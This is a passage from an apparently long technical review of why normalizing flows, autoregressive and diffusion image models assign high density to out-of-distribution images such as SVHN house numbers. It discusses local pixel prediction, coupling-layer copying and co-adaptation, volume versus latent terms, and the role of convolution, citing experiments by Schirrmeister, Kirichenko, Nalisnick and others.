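Schirrmeister and colleagues compared these contributions between Glow models trained on different datasets. The full log densities correlate at 0.99 on average, but the contributions of the final scale, $c_3$, correlate at only 0.26. So what a model learned specifically from its own training set appears mostly at the final scale. This scale produces a quarter of the latent values, but $c_3$ has little influence on the ranking of images because it varies much less from image to image than the contributions of the first two scales.

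Two manipulations of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 support this interpretation. Because the network is invertible, Schirrmeister and colleagues could combine $z_1$ and $z_2$ from one image with $z_3$ from another and run the network backwards to generate the corresponding picture. The object in the picture always came from the image that supplied $z_3$. In the second manipulation, they held $z_3$ fixed and adjusted $z_1$ and $z_2$ to maximize the density, which blurred the fine structure until only the overall shape remained. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows directly that removing local detail raises the density while the object stays the same.

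### A model that uses only 24 pixels

A high correlation between a local score and a full density still leaves open how many bits local features account for. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, measured this by building an autoregressive model that has no access to anything else. Their local model predicts the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ only from $N_h(i,j)$, the set of earlier pixels within a horizon $h$:

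$$p_{\text{local}}(x) = \prod_{i,j} p\big(x_{ij} \,\big|\, N_h(i,j)\big)$$

The set $N_h(i,j)$ contains the $h$ pixels immediately to the left of the current pixel and a block of $h$ rows directly above it, $2h+1$ columns wide and horizontally centred on it. That is $2h(h+1)$ pixels, or 24 for $h=3$. A full model uses all the earlier pixels, of which there are 1,023 for the bottom-right pixel of a CIFAR-10 image.

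Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh built the local model by modifying a PixelCNN. Its first layer is a masked convolution with a window of width $2h+1$, and every later layer uses 1 by 1 convolutions, which process each position separately and so add no pixels from outside that window. The full model used for comparison has 3 by 3 convolutions in its later layers, so its receptive field grows with depth. They trained both kinds of model on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10 and scored several test sets in bits per dimension, including KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

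| Training set | Test set | Full model | Local model, $h=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

An uncompressed image takes 8.00 bits per value. On CIFAR-10, the full model saves 4.88 of those bits, and the local model saves 4.75, or 97% as much. The full model gains only the remaining 0.13 bits per value, or about 400 bits per photograph, from the rest of the image.

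The local model reproduces the inverted ranking on its own. It encodes SVHN images in 1.12 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 photographs, a gap of about 3,400 bits per image. The full model's wider view helps with photographs but not with house numbers, which narrows the gap by only 400 bits.

However, the 97% is specific to this PixelCNN. The cascaded diffusion model that compresses CIFAR-10 to 2.37 bits per dimension saves much more than either of these models. Some of the additional saving may come from distant pixels and some from better use of near ones, so non-local features could account for a larger share of the saving in a stronger model.

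### Widening the horizon

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh also trained local models with different horizons on Fashion-MNIST. The scores are again in bits per dimension.

| Horizon $h$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels available for each prediction | 4 | 12 | 24 | 40 | 60 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.17 | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| MNIST | 1.54 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| KMNIST | 2.54 | 2.43 | 2.44 | 2.46 | 2.47 |

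Going from 4 pixels to 12 improves the score on all three datasets. Beyond 12, the score keeps improving slightly on clothing but gets slightly worse on digits and characters.

Relations between neighbouring pixels hold in almost all images, while relations across longer distances depend on what the picture shows. If the pixels above and to the left are all black, the next one is probably black too, whether the picture shows a shirt or a handwritten seven. An edge that has run diagonally for three pixels will probably continue in either. But the edge of a sleeve also helps predict where the body of the shirt begins, and digits have no similar relation. A model that has learned this relation predicts shirts better, but on digits it will sometimes make a confident wrong prediction, and the pixel then takes more bits to encode than if the prediction had been uncertain.

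*Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) similarly argues that in diffusion models, features that need correct long-range dependencies generalize less well than local patterns because they are specific to particular images. It also cites a finding that diffusion transformers generalize better when their attention is restricted to nearby positions, so the advantage of local relations is apparently not confined to convolutional networks.

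The evidence that a wider view lowers the density of outside images is weak. MNIST's score worsens by only 0.03 bits per dimension between $h=2$ and $h=5$. For models trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh report a standard deviation of 0.02 between training runs. The SVHN score of these models improves from 2.21 at $h=2$ to 2.16 at $h=3$ and then stays at 2.15, while the CIFAR-10 score improves from 3.38 to 3.25. They suspect that a more flexible model would overfit to non-local features on colour images too, but they did not test this. Both experiments do support the claim that a wider view stops helping with outside images before it stops helping with the training distribution.

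### What the same bias is good for

High density on unfamiliar images helps compression because it means smaller files. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh point out that compression and out-of-distribution detection therefore place opposite requirements on a model. They turned their local model into a compressor called NeLLoC, trained it on the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10, and tested it on SVHN and on 49,032 full-sized ImageNet photographs, which average about 500 by 374 pixels.

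| Compressor | Model size (MB) | SVHN (bits per dimension) | ImageNet (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | none | 5.68 | 5.12 |
| WebP | none | 3.04 | 3.66 |
| FLIF | none | 2.93 | 3.51 |
| HiLLoC, trained on CIFAR-10 | 156.4 | 2.29 | 3.42 |
| NeLLoC, smallest version | 0.49 | 2.23 | 3.30 |
| NeLLoC, largest version | 2.75 | 2.13 | 3.24 |

PNG, WebP and FLIF are general-purpose formats, and HiLLoC is a neural compressor with 24 layers of latent variables. NeLLoC compresses both datasets better than all of them, although its training images included no house numbers or full-sized photographs. It can handle pictures of any size because it predicts each pixel only from its neighbours. HiLLoC does slightly better on the large photographs, at 3.25 against 3.29, when both models are trained on small versions of ImageNet pictures. This fits the idea that non-local features help mainly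 when the training images resemble the ones to be compressed.

Local models also decompress faster. A full autoregressive model has to recover pixels one at a time, which takes 1,024 steps for a 32 by 32 image. In a local model, two pixels far enough apart don't depend on each other, so a computer can recover them at the same time. *Parallel Neural Local Lossless Compression* (Zhang, Townsend and colleagues, 2022) shows that a $D$ by $D$ image then takes $D + (D-1)(h+1)$ steps, which is 156 for $D=32$ and $h=3$. On a laptop, decompressing a 1,024 by 1,024 image took 73 seconds instead of 476, with no loss of compression.

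A convolutional model also learns more from the same training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with 1,024 pixel positions, and a convolution applies the same weights at every position. The model therefore has 51.2 million examples from which to learn how to predict a pixel from its neighbours, whereas a network with separate weights for each position has only 50,000 examples per position. This helps the convolutional model assign higher density to images from the training distribution. On Fashion-MNIST, the convolutional Glow of Schirrmeister and colleagues scores 2.9 bits per dimension (lower means higher density), against 4.8 for a shallower, fully connected one.

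### New images from old patches

At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model's network estimates the score, the direction in which to change the pixels to make the noisy image more probable. For a finite training set, the best possible score has an exact formula. A network that matched it would only reproduce training images, which is the diffusion counterpart of a density with a spike on each training image. Real diffusion models produce new images, so something must keep them from reaching this optimum. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) argue that locality and translation equivariance, the two assumptions built into convolution, do this in convolutional networks.

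They derived the best score available to a model that obeys both. Let $y$ be the noisy image, $y_i$ one of its pixels and $y_{\Omega_i}$ the square patch around that pixel. The quantity $\bar\alpha$ measures how much of the original image is left, and falls from 1 to 0 as noise is added. The best score for the pixel is then

$$s_i(y) = \sum_{q} W_q\,\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,q_0 - y_i}{1-\bar\alpha}, \qquad W_q \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y_{\Omega_i} - \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,q\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha)}\right)$$

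The sum runs over every patch $q$ of the same size from any position in any training image, $q_0$ is the central pixel of that patch, and the weights $W_q$ add up to one. Each pixel therefore moves towards the central pixels of the training patches that best match its surroundings. As the noise disappears, the weight concentrates on a single patch. Pixels far apart can match patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic of training patches.

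Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. The unrestricted optimum can produce only these two. The optimum restricted to 3 by 3 patches can produce any black-and-white image in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it, and the number of such images grows exponentially with image size.

To test the theory, they generated images from the same starting noise with the formula and with trained convolutional networks, then compared the results pixel by pixel. They had to calibrate one quantity, the patch width, which shrinks as the noise decreases. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the formula typically explained about 90% or more of the variance in the networks' outputs. For a CIFAR-10 network with attention layers, which connect distant positions directly, it explained a median of 77%, compared with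 48% for the formula without the two restrictions.

The formula even reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg without information about how many legs are elsewhere.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to diffusion models with discrete values and shows how much locality simplifies the problem. If each pixel takes one of $K$ values, there are $K^{HW}$ possible images of $H$ by $W$ pixels, but only $K^{w^2}$ possible patches of width $w$. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of width 3, that is $2^{784}$ possible images but only 512 possible patches, all of which can appear many times in a modest training set.

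Kamb and Ganguli examined generated images rather than densities, but their theory suggests why a convolutional model would be poor at detecting unfamiliar content. The restriction that allows it to produce new images also stops it from telling whether familiar patches are arranged sensibly.

### Images or architecture?

None of the correlation tests on colour images isolates the effect of convolution. The Glow models trained on different datasets, the Glow restricted to patches and both versions of PixelCNN are all convolutional. If pixels in natural images are highly predictable from their neighbours, any accurate model must use this, whatever its architecture, and will assign high density to smooth images. The local autoregressive model varies how far away a pixel can be and still inform a prediction, but it is still convolutional, and Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh note that a recurrent network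 or a transformer could implement the same restriction. Schirrmeister and colleagues did train a fully connected Glow on CIFAR-10, but its densities correlate at 0.86 with those of a convolutional Glow.

Researchers who study diffusion models disagree about the same point. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that networks rely on nearby pixels because of correlations in the images, not because of convolution. Their main evidence is that the best linear denoiser has similar locality. For an image with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, that denoiser is

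$$\hat{x} = \mu + \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the pixel values in the dataset. The formula contains no convolution and no restriction on distance. In ordinary photographs, however, a pixel correlates most strongly with its neighbours, so the estimate for each pixel depends mainly on them. Lukoianov and colleagues found drastically different patterns on specialized datasets, which would be hard to explain if convolution fixed the pattern. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) adopts their view.

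Kamb and Ganguli's results also point this way. One of their networks could use a window 17 pixels wide, and another could use the entire image. Both narrowed the area they used to less than about five pixels wide in the late stages, so the limits of the architecture did not determine how locally they worked.

Data statistics cannot be the whole explanation either. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of the U-Net, a convolutional network, on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated images from the same starting noise. A U-Net repeatedly shrinks the image and then enlarges it, and more shrinking steps let each output pixel depend on a wider area. With two steps, the faces were badly distorted. With three, the network produced fairly realistic new faces, and with four it mostly copied training images. Reducing the number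 of channels made the faces blurry, even though each output pixel still depended on an equally wide area.

These networks are all convolutional and trained on the same data, yet they learned very different distributions. Convolution is therefore not a single bias with a fixed strength. The small training set may exaggerate the differences, since *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* cites earlier findings that diffusion models with different designs tend to produce similar images when trained on the same data.

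*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) leaves architecture out of its experiments on the grounds that controlled comparisons are delicate. Comparing the densities that different architectures assign to images is difficult for the same reason. A network without convolution usually also differs from a convolutional one in size, depth and how well it fits the training images, and any of these differences could change the density it assigns to images of house numbers.

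## How does a normalizing flow come to give an unrelated image high density?

Because architectures differ in many ways at once, it helps to trace where an image's density comes from within a single model. Flows suit this well because their log density is a sum of contributions from individual layers. Kirichenko and colleagues analyzed RealNVP and Glow this way. Both models detect out-of-distribution images poorly in their experiments. When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, RealNVP reaches an AUROC of 6.0% and Glow 5.5%. When trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested against MNIST, they reach 10.8% and 13.3%.

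### One digit in a coupling layer

Take a RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST and give it a handwritten seven, an image $x$ of 784 pixels. A mask divides the pixels into a visible half $x_{\text{id}}$, which the first coupling layer copies, and a hidden half $x_{\text{change}}$, which it shifts and scales. The network that computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from the visible pixels is what Kirichenko and colleagues call the st-network:

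$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big)$$

The layer's log-determinant is again the sum of its scales. (RealNVP's original formula scales first and shifts afterwards, which makes no difference to what the layer can compute.) The next layer swaps the two halves, and so on until the last layer outputs the latent values $z$. Leaving aside the normalization steps between layers, the log density of the seven is

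$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{784} z_i^2 - \frac{784}{2}\log 2\pi}_{\text{latent term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_i s_i}_{\text{volume term}}$$

A large $s$ raises the volume term, but it also magnifies $x_{\text{change}}+t$, which moves $z$ away from zero and lowers the latent term. A large $s$ therefore raises the density overall only if $x_{\text{change}}+t$ is already close to zero, which means $-t$ must predict the hidden pixels well. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that an image gets high density whenever the coupling layers can predict its hidden pixels accurately, whether or not the image resembles clothing.

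A single pixel shows how much accuracy is worth. Let $e = x_{\text{change}} + t$ be the prediction error and suppose that the result goes straight into the latent vector. The pixel then contributes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2\exp(2s) + s$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $e^2\exp(2s) = 1$, so the best scale is $s = -\ln|e|$. The contribution is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2} - \ln|e|$. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore adds $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats (about 3.3 bits). By the same arithmetic, errors about 2.1 times smaller on house numbers than on photographs would produce Glow's gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between the two.

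The network cannot set $s$ to $-\ln|e|$, because it cannot compute the error without the hidden pixel. Instead, it predicts the likely size of the error from the visible pixels. The next table gives the pixel's contribution, in nats, when that prediction is right and when it is wrong.

| Scale chosen for an error of | Actual error 0.1 | Actual error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ($s = 2.3$) | 0.9 | 1.4 |
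| 0.01 ($s = 4.6$) | −46.3 | 3.2 |

Too small a scale lowers the log-likelihood by under 2 nats, while too large a scale lowers it by 47. A network trained on varied images should therefore output a large scale only where the visible pixels nearly guarantee that the prediction error will be small. Smooth regions meet that condition in images of both clothing and digits. The heavy penalty for overconfidence may also explain why Kim and Yoon needed so little noise to push the density of house-number images below that of photographs.

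The scale cannot grow without limit even there. The noise added in training has a standard deviation of 0.29 grey levels, so even the best prediction has a typical error at least that large.

### Copying from neighbours

RealNVP's masks make it easy to predict hidden pixels from their neighbours. A checkerboard mask hides every other pixel, so a hidden pixel away from the border has a visible neighbour on all four sides. The later layers of each scale use a channel-wise mask. A squeeze operation first splits the image into four smaller copies, each made of every second pixel in every second row, and stacks them as channels. The mask then hides two of the four copies, which also leaves each hidden pixel with visible neighbours. Glow also squeezes the image and masks by channel.

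Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the outputs of the st-networks as images. In a small RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST, with two coupling layers and checkerboard masks, the networks predict the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although the training set contained no digits. The scales are largest in the background and in large patches of one colour. A bigger RealNVP trained on ImageNet behaves the same way on a CelebA face, where $-t$ in the first layers closely matches the face.

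These are visualizations of a few images rather than measurements, but they illustrate how the checkerboard mask itself creates a bias towards local features, in addition to the bias from the convolutions inside the st-network. Training would strongly push even a network without convolutions to use the four adjacent pixels if the mask always left them visible.

### Passing information between layers

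To find out what happens when hidden pixels have no visible neighbours, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the checkerboard with horizontal masks. The first layer changes the bottom half of the image using the top half, the second changes the top using the bottom, and the third changes the bottom again. Only hidden pixels along the middle of the image still have visible neighbours.

In a three-layer flow of this kind trained on Fashion-MNIST, the first layer predicts the bottom half of the image poorly and seems to change the image very little. The second layer, however, predicts the top half almost perfectly. The same happens when the flow is given MNIST digits, which is surprising because a network trained only on clothing cannot predict the top of a digit from the bottom alone.

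Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to what they call coupling layer co-adaptation. The first layer encodes information about the top half of the image in small changes to the bottom half, and the second layer decodes it. The second layer also encodes information about the bottom half in the top half, and the third layer decodes that.

A toy example shows how that is possible. Suppose the top half of an image is the whole number 3 and the bottom half is 7. The first layer can add a tenth of the top number to the bottom one, which gives 7.3. This doesn't change the volume term, because $s$ is zero. The second layer receives 7.3, recovers the 3 from the decimal place, and so predicts the top number exactly and can apply a large scale to it. The noise added in training would obscure this code, so a real flow has to use a more robust one, but encoding and decoding still work for any pair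 of numbers, whatever image they come from.

Simple images again have an advantage. Large patches of one colour contain little information, so they are easier to encode and decode, and to predict from neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that co-adaptation also occurs under checkerboard and channel-wise masks, where it would be harder to distinguish from copying. They demonstrated it only with horizontal masks, in a flow they built to make it visible.

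### Unseen digits in the latent vector

If a flow removes the predictable part of each pixel, the latent vector should contain what was hard to predict, such as edges. Each latent value in RealNVP corresponds to a position in the image, so one can check this by displaying the latent vector as an image.

For a RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST, the latent pictures look mostly like noise, but the edges of an MNIST digit are recognizable in them. The edges become clear after averaging the latent vectors of 40 copies of the digit, each with a different sample of the noise used in training. Batch normalization rescales the values between layers by their mean and spread, which are normally computed from the training set. When they are computed from the current batch instead, the latent pictures of clothing show no visible structure, but the latent picture of a seven still shows the digit's shape.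 Kirichenko and colleagues found similar traces of house numbers in a flow trained on CelebA, although some edges of CelebA faces were visible too.

A latent vector that looks like a seven is clearly not a typical sample of Gaussian noise, but the latent term does not reflect this because it depends only on the sum of the squared values. Shuffling the 784 values would destroy the seven without changing the latent term.

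The flow has still learned something about faces. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues took the latent vectors of photographs, faces and house numbers under the CelebA flow, replaced the values for a 10 by 10 square in the centre with Gaussian noise, and ran the flow backwards. The flow reproduced the surroundings almost unchanged and generated a face in the square, partly matched to the background. Knowledge of faces therefore affects what the flow generates far more than it affects the density of an existing image. In the published version of the paper, Kirichenko and colleagues leave open how flows generate such samples.

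### Blocking the shortcuts

If copying and co-adaptation cause the high density of unfamiliar images, removing them should lower it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training RealNVP models of the same size, with eight coupling layers and no squeeze operations, under three masks. The horizontal mask mostly prevents copying from neighbours but allows co-adaptation. The third mask, which they call the cycle mask, hinders both. It divides the image into quadrants, and each layer changes one quadrant using only the previous quadrant in the cycle. Information about a quadrant has to pass through the other three before a layer can use it to predict that quadrant.

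A separate experiment kept the standard masks but narrowed the st-network. Two fully connected layers halfway through the network compressed its intermediate output to $l$ numbers and then expanded it again. The experiment used $l$ = 100, 50 and 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 150, 80 and 30 for CelebA. With $l = 10$, the network has to predict hundreds of hidden pixels from ten numbers, which are far too few to copy the visible pixels one by one.

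| Version of RealNVP | Trained on Fashion-MNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | digits higher | house numbers higher |
| Horizontal mask | digits higher on average, ranking improved | house numbers higher on average, ranking improved |
| Cycle mask | clothing higher on average | house numbers slightly higher |
| Narrowest bottleneck | clothing much higher | house numbers slightly higher |

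Both changes reversed the ranking of clothing and digits. A bottleneck of width 100 was enough to give clothing the higher density, though the two sets of densities still overlapped more than at widths of 50 or 10. As the bottleneck narrowed, the density of the digits fell while that of the clothing stayed the same, as out-of-distribution detection requires. On faces and house numbers, both changes narrowed the gap without closing it.

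The outputs of the st-network at width 10 support the proposed mechanism more directly. The network no longer predicts the hidden pixels of digits accurately, and in the middle layers its shifts and scales for a digit look like clothing. The narrow network can apparently represent only what is common in its training set, so its predictions are wrong for anything else.

The cycle mask seems to have made the model fit worse. In the histograms of Kirichenko and colleagues, the plotted range for the CelebA models runs from about −15,000 to −6,000 nats with the checkerboard mask and from −18,000 to −9,000 with the cycle mask, which suggests that the faces themselves lost density. Part of the improvement in ranking may therefore trade away accuracy in density estimation, the usual purpose of flows.

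In the mask experiment, the st-networks were convolutional under every mask, but the ranking of clothing and digits still changed. Convolution alone is therefore not sufficient to produce the inverted ranking, at least for this pair. The bottleneck experiment is harder to interpret because it changes two things at once, and their effects can't be separated. The fully connected layers limit how much information gets through, but they also interrupt the convolutional structure, since each of the $l$ numbers can depend on the whole image.

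### Latent term or volume term?

Nalisnick and colleagues computed the latent and volume terms separately for their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The latent term is slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, roughly as one would hope, but the volume term is clearly higher for SVHN and outweighs that difference.

Lu and colleagues found that the volume term also dominates within a single dataset. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under Glow and by each term separately. The density ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term ranking and 0.5880 with the latent term ranking. The rankings by the two terms have a correlation of 0.5366 with each other.

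Lu and colleagues attribute the small influence of the latent term to the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussians, whose samples nearly all lie at about the same distance from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, the latent term of a true Gaussian sample has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3072/2}$, about 39 nats or 57 bits, while 3,300 bits separate the average house number from the average photograph. The latent term also has little influence in the one-pixel example. At the best scale, the squared latent value is exactly one whatever the error was, so the latent term stays constant and a better prediction increases the density only through $s$.

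These results suggest that the volume term causes the high density, but SVHN still received higher density than the CIFAR-10 training images from a Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. Nalisnick and colleagues trained this model to test the volume term, which they also suspected on theoretical grounds because it rewards the flow for being sensitive to small changes in the image, and researchers have long penalized other networks for that sensitivity. The model's coupling layers only shift and never scale, so $s$ is always zero. Its 1 by 1 convolutions, which mix the channels, still change the volume, but by an amount that depends only on their weights.

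Accurate prediction explains this result too. When a flow cannot turn a small error into a large scale, the error stays small in the latent vector, which raises the latent term. Predictable images then benefit through the latent term instead of the volume term, but they benefit less. If the flow has found the best overall scale, the squared latent values of the training images average one, which lowers the latent term by half a nat per value. An image with no prediction error would avoid only that reduction, which equals 0.72 bits per dimension. The ordinary Glow's gap between training photographs and house numbers is about 1.0 bits per dimension, more than any constant-volume flow scaled in this way could produce. The inverted ranking therefore doesn't require a varying volume term, but a varying term allows a larger gap.

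The published code for Glow uses a sigmoid in place of the exponential, so each coupling layer can shrink the hidden values but never stretch them. Nalisnick and colleagues report that the problem remains under this milder restriction too.

Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, prove that flows with constant volume cannot approximate every distribution, however large their networks are. The density of an image in such a flow is the latent density times a constant, so with a Gaussian latent distribution the model's density can have only one peak. When trained on two-dimensional data with two clusters, such a flow gave both clusters the wrong density and left a thin bridge of high density between them. A constant-volume Glow may therefore give house numbers higher density than photographs partly because it fits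 photographs badly. The Glow experiment shows that this can happen without a varying volume term, but it does not show that the latent term plays the same role in an ordinary Glow.

### The variance of the pixels

Nalisnick and colleagues used the constant-volume model to derive their own explanation, which rests on pixel variance instead of prediction. They approximated the log density by a second-order expansion around the average image, which is roughly the same for both datasets. What remains is a comparison of variances:

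$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent distribution, and each $\alpha_c$ depends on the weights of the 1 by 1 convolutions. The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the red, green and blue channels. They are all positive, so the formula predicts higher density for SVHN whatever the weights are. It also predicts that reducing an image's contrast raises its density, and Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed this by moving the pixel values of both datasets towards mid-grey.

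Lower contrast also makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so the same outcome follows from an explanation based on prediction. The derivation also leaves out the parts of the flow where prediction happens. It keeps the derivatives of the 1 by 1 convolutions but drops those of the shifts $t$, and it assumes that pixels are uncorrelated. Lu and colleagues reject the variance explanation because, in their experiments, a small amount of noise reverses the ranking but leaves the variances almost unchanged.

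Variance could still affect density before training. Lu and colleagues found that the ranking from an untrained Glow correlates at 0.48 with the ranking from a trained one. A common way to initialize Glow, which Nalisnick and colleagues also used, sets the last layer of each coupling network to zero, so the network's shifts and scales are initially the same for every image. Density then depends mainly on how far the pixel values are from the centre of their range, so low-contrast images tend to get higher density. It is uncertain whether this explains the 0.48 correlation.

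### Flows with other kinds of layer

Coupling layers are only one way to build a flow. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) compared five flows trained on CIFAR-10, including Glow and its constant-volume version. Two of the others, iResNet and ResFlow, don't use masks to hide pixels. Each of their layers adds a correction of limited strength to the whole image. The test images ranged from simple to complex and included random noise averaged over blocks of different sizes, as well as CIFAR-10 photographs that were either smoothed or made noisier.

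In all five flows, simpler images had latent vectors closer to the centre and therefore a higher latent term. In the three flows with a varying volume term, that term was also higher for simpler images. Copying hidden pixels thus explains how RealNVP and Glow favour simple images, but it cannot be the only way a flow can do so.

Osada and colleagues also suggest why Glow's latent term hardly separates house numbers from photographs. In their account, unfamiliarity makes the latent vector of a house number longer, simplicity makes it shorter, and the two effects happen to cancel for this pair of datasets. The latent vectors of both datasets do have lengths close to 55.4, the square root of 3,072. However, the lengthening effect is an assumption, since the measurement gives only the net result.

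The basic shift-and-scale step has outlived the convolutional networks that once computed it. *Normalizing Flow Maps*, a paper from 2026, describes transformer autoregressive flows as the state of the art for sample quality and scale. In block $b$ of *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026), the update for element $j$ of the sequence is

$$z_j^{b+1} = \big(z_j^b - \mu(z_{<j}^b)\big)\odot\exp\big(-\alpha(z_{<j}^b)\big)$$

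A transformer computes the prediction $\mu$ and the log scale $\alpha$ from the earlier elements $z_{<j}$, and successive blocks run through the sequence in opposite directions. The sign of the scale differs from RealNVP's, but the arithmetic of the one-pixel example still applies. The flow can therefore assign more density when the prediction error is smaller, even though a transformer makes the predictions instead of a convolutional network.

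## Is convolution the cause, or do other networks show the same preference?

A transformer can make the predictions inside a flow, so it should be possible to remove the convolutions from a density model and check whether it still assigns high density to unfamiliar images. In the most direct test of this kind, Schirrmeister and colleagues built a version of Glow from fully connected layers, trained it on Fashion-MNIST, and compared the densities it gave to clothing and to MNIST digits.

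| | Convolutional Glow | Fully connected Glow |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, clothing against digits | 15% | 81% |
| Bits per dimension on clothing | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Rank correlation between a model trained on clothing and one trained on digits | 0.85 | −0.2 |

Without convolution, clothing usually has a higher density than digits, as out-of-distribution detection requires. The last row shows that two convolutional models rank images in much the same order even when one was trained on clothing and the other on digits. The rankings from the two fully connected models have little in common, so they depend on the training data. Schirrmeister and colleagues conclude that convolution biases a model towards local features, which makes detection worse.

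### What else changed

The fully connected Glow keeps the original's three scales and the rearrangement of pixels at the start of each. Within a scale, it flattens the grid into a vector, which has 3,072 values for a colour image at the first scale. Each coupling layer passes half of the vector through two hidden layers of 512 units to produce a shift and a scaling factor for every value in the other half. To train the model quickly on a single graphics processor, Schirrmeister and colleagues used eight coupling blocks per scale instead of 32.

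The researchers also changed the step that mixes values before each coupling layer. The ordinary Glow's 1 by 1 convolutions never mix different positions. In the fully connected version, a matrix mixes all 3,072 values, and they froze it at its random starting values to keep training stable.

The random mixing makes the result harder to interpret. After the first mixing step, every value is a weighted sum over the whole image, so a coupling layer can no longer copy a hidden value from its visible neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the ranking of clothing and digits by changing the mask while keeping the convolutions. The fully connected Glow removes both the convolutions and the easy copying, and either change might account for the 81%.

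The fully connected model also fits its training distribution much worse, needing about two thirds more bits per clothing image. A worse fit can improve detection without any change of architecture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* demonstrates this with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to image features. As the covariance moves from the one measured in the data towards the identity matrix, held-out in-distribution images lose density, but the AUROC against a set of foreign images rises steadily. A bad fit does not guarantee good detection, since the worst-fitting RealNVP models in the same paper were poor detectors. Still, the Fashion-MNIST experiment does not show how a fully connected model would rank digits if it reached 2.9 bits per dimension. Schirrmeister and colleagues designed it to show the effect of a different bias, and say they did not aim for the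 best possible density.

### The fully connected model on photographs

For colour images, Schirrmeister and colleagues report rank correlations but no AUROC for the fully connected Glow. When it is trained on CIFAR-10, its rank correlation with a convolutional Glow is 0.86 if the latter is trained on CIFAR-10, 0.86 if on Tiny Images and 0.90 if on SVHN. These correlations are much higher than the −0.2 for the clothing and digit models.

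They may even imply that the model ranks house numbers above photographs. Suppose a model with AUROC $A$ scores equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The correlation between an image's rank and its membership of CIFAR-10 is then $\sqrt{3}\,(A-\tfrac12)$, which comes to −0.714 for the convolutional Glow with its AUROC of 8.8%. A second model whose ranking correlates with the first at 0.86 can't have just any correlation with membership. The highest value that is mathematically possible is

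$$0.86\times(-0.714)+\sqrt{(1-0.86^2)(1-0.714^2)}\approx-0.26$$

This corresponds to an AUROC of about 35%, so the fully connected model would get the ranking wrong more often than right. The calculation holds only if the 0.86 covers both datasets in equal numbers. If it covers CIFAR-10 photographs alone, it doesn't restrict the AUROC.

Position in the image could explain why clothing and photographs give such different results. Pictures of clothing are centred on a black background. A fully connected layer has separate weights for every position, so it can learn that a shirt fills the middle of the picture, while a handwritten seven leaves most of that area black. Objects in CIFAR-10 appear in many places and poses, so there is less for the layer to learn about position, and smoothness remains the most useful regularity. If so, dropping convolution would help with centred images, perhaps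 including faces, and do little for ordinary photographs. This is a guess, and the first thing to check would be the missing AUROC for colour images.

### A transformer that ranks photographs

Lu and colleagues compared trained networks of very different designs to see whether they assign high density to the same CIFAR-10 test images.

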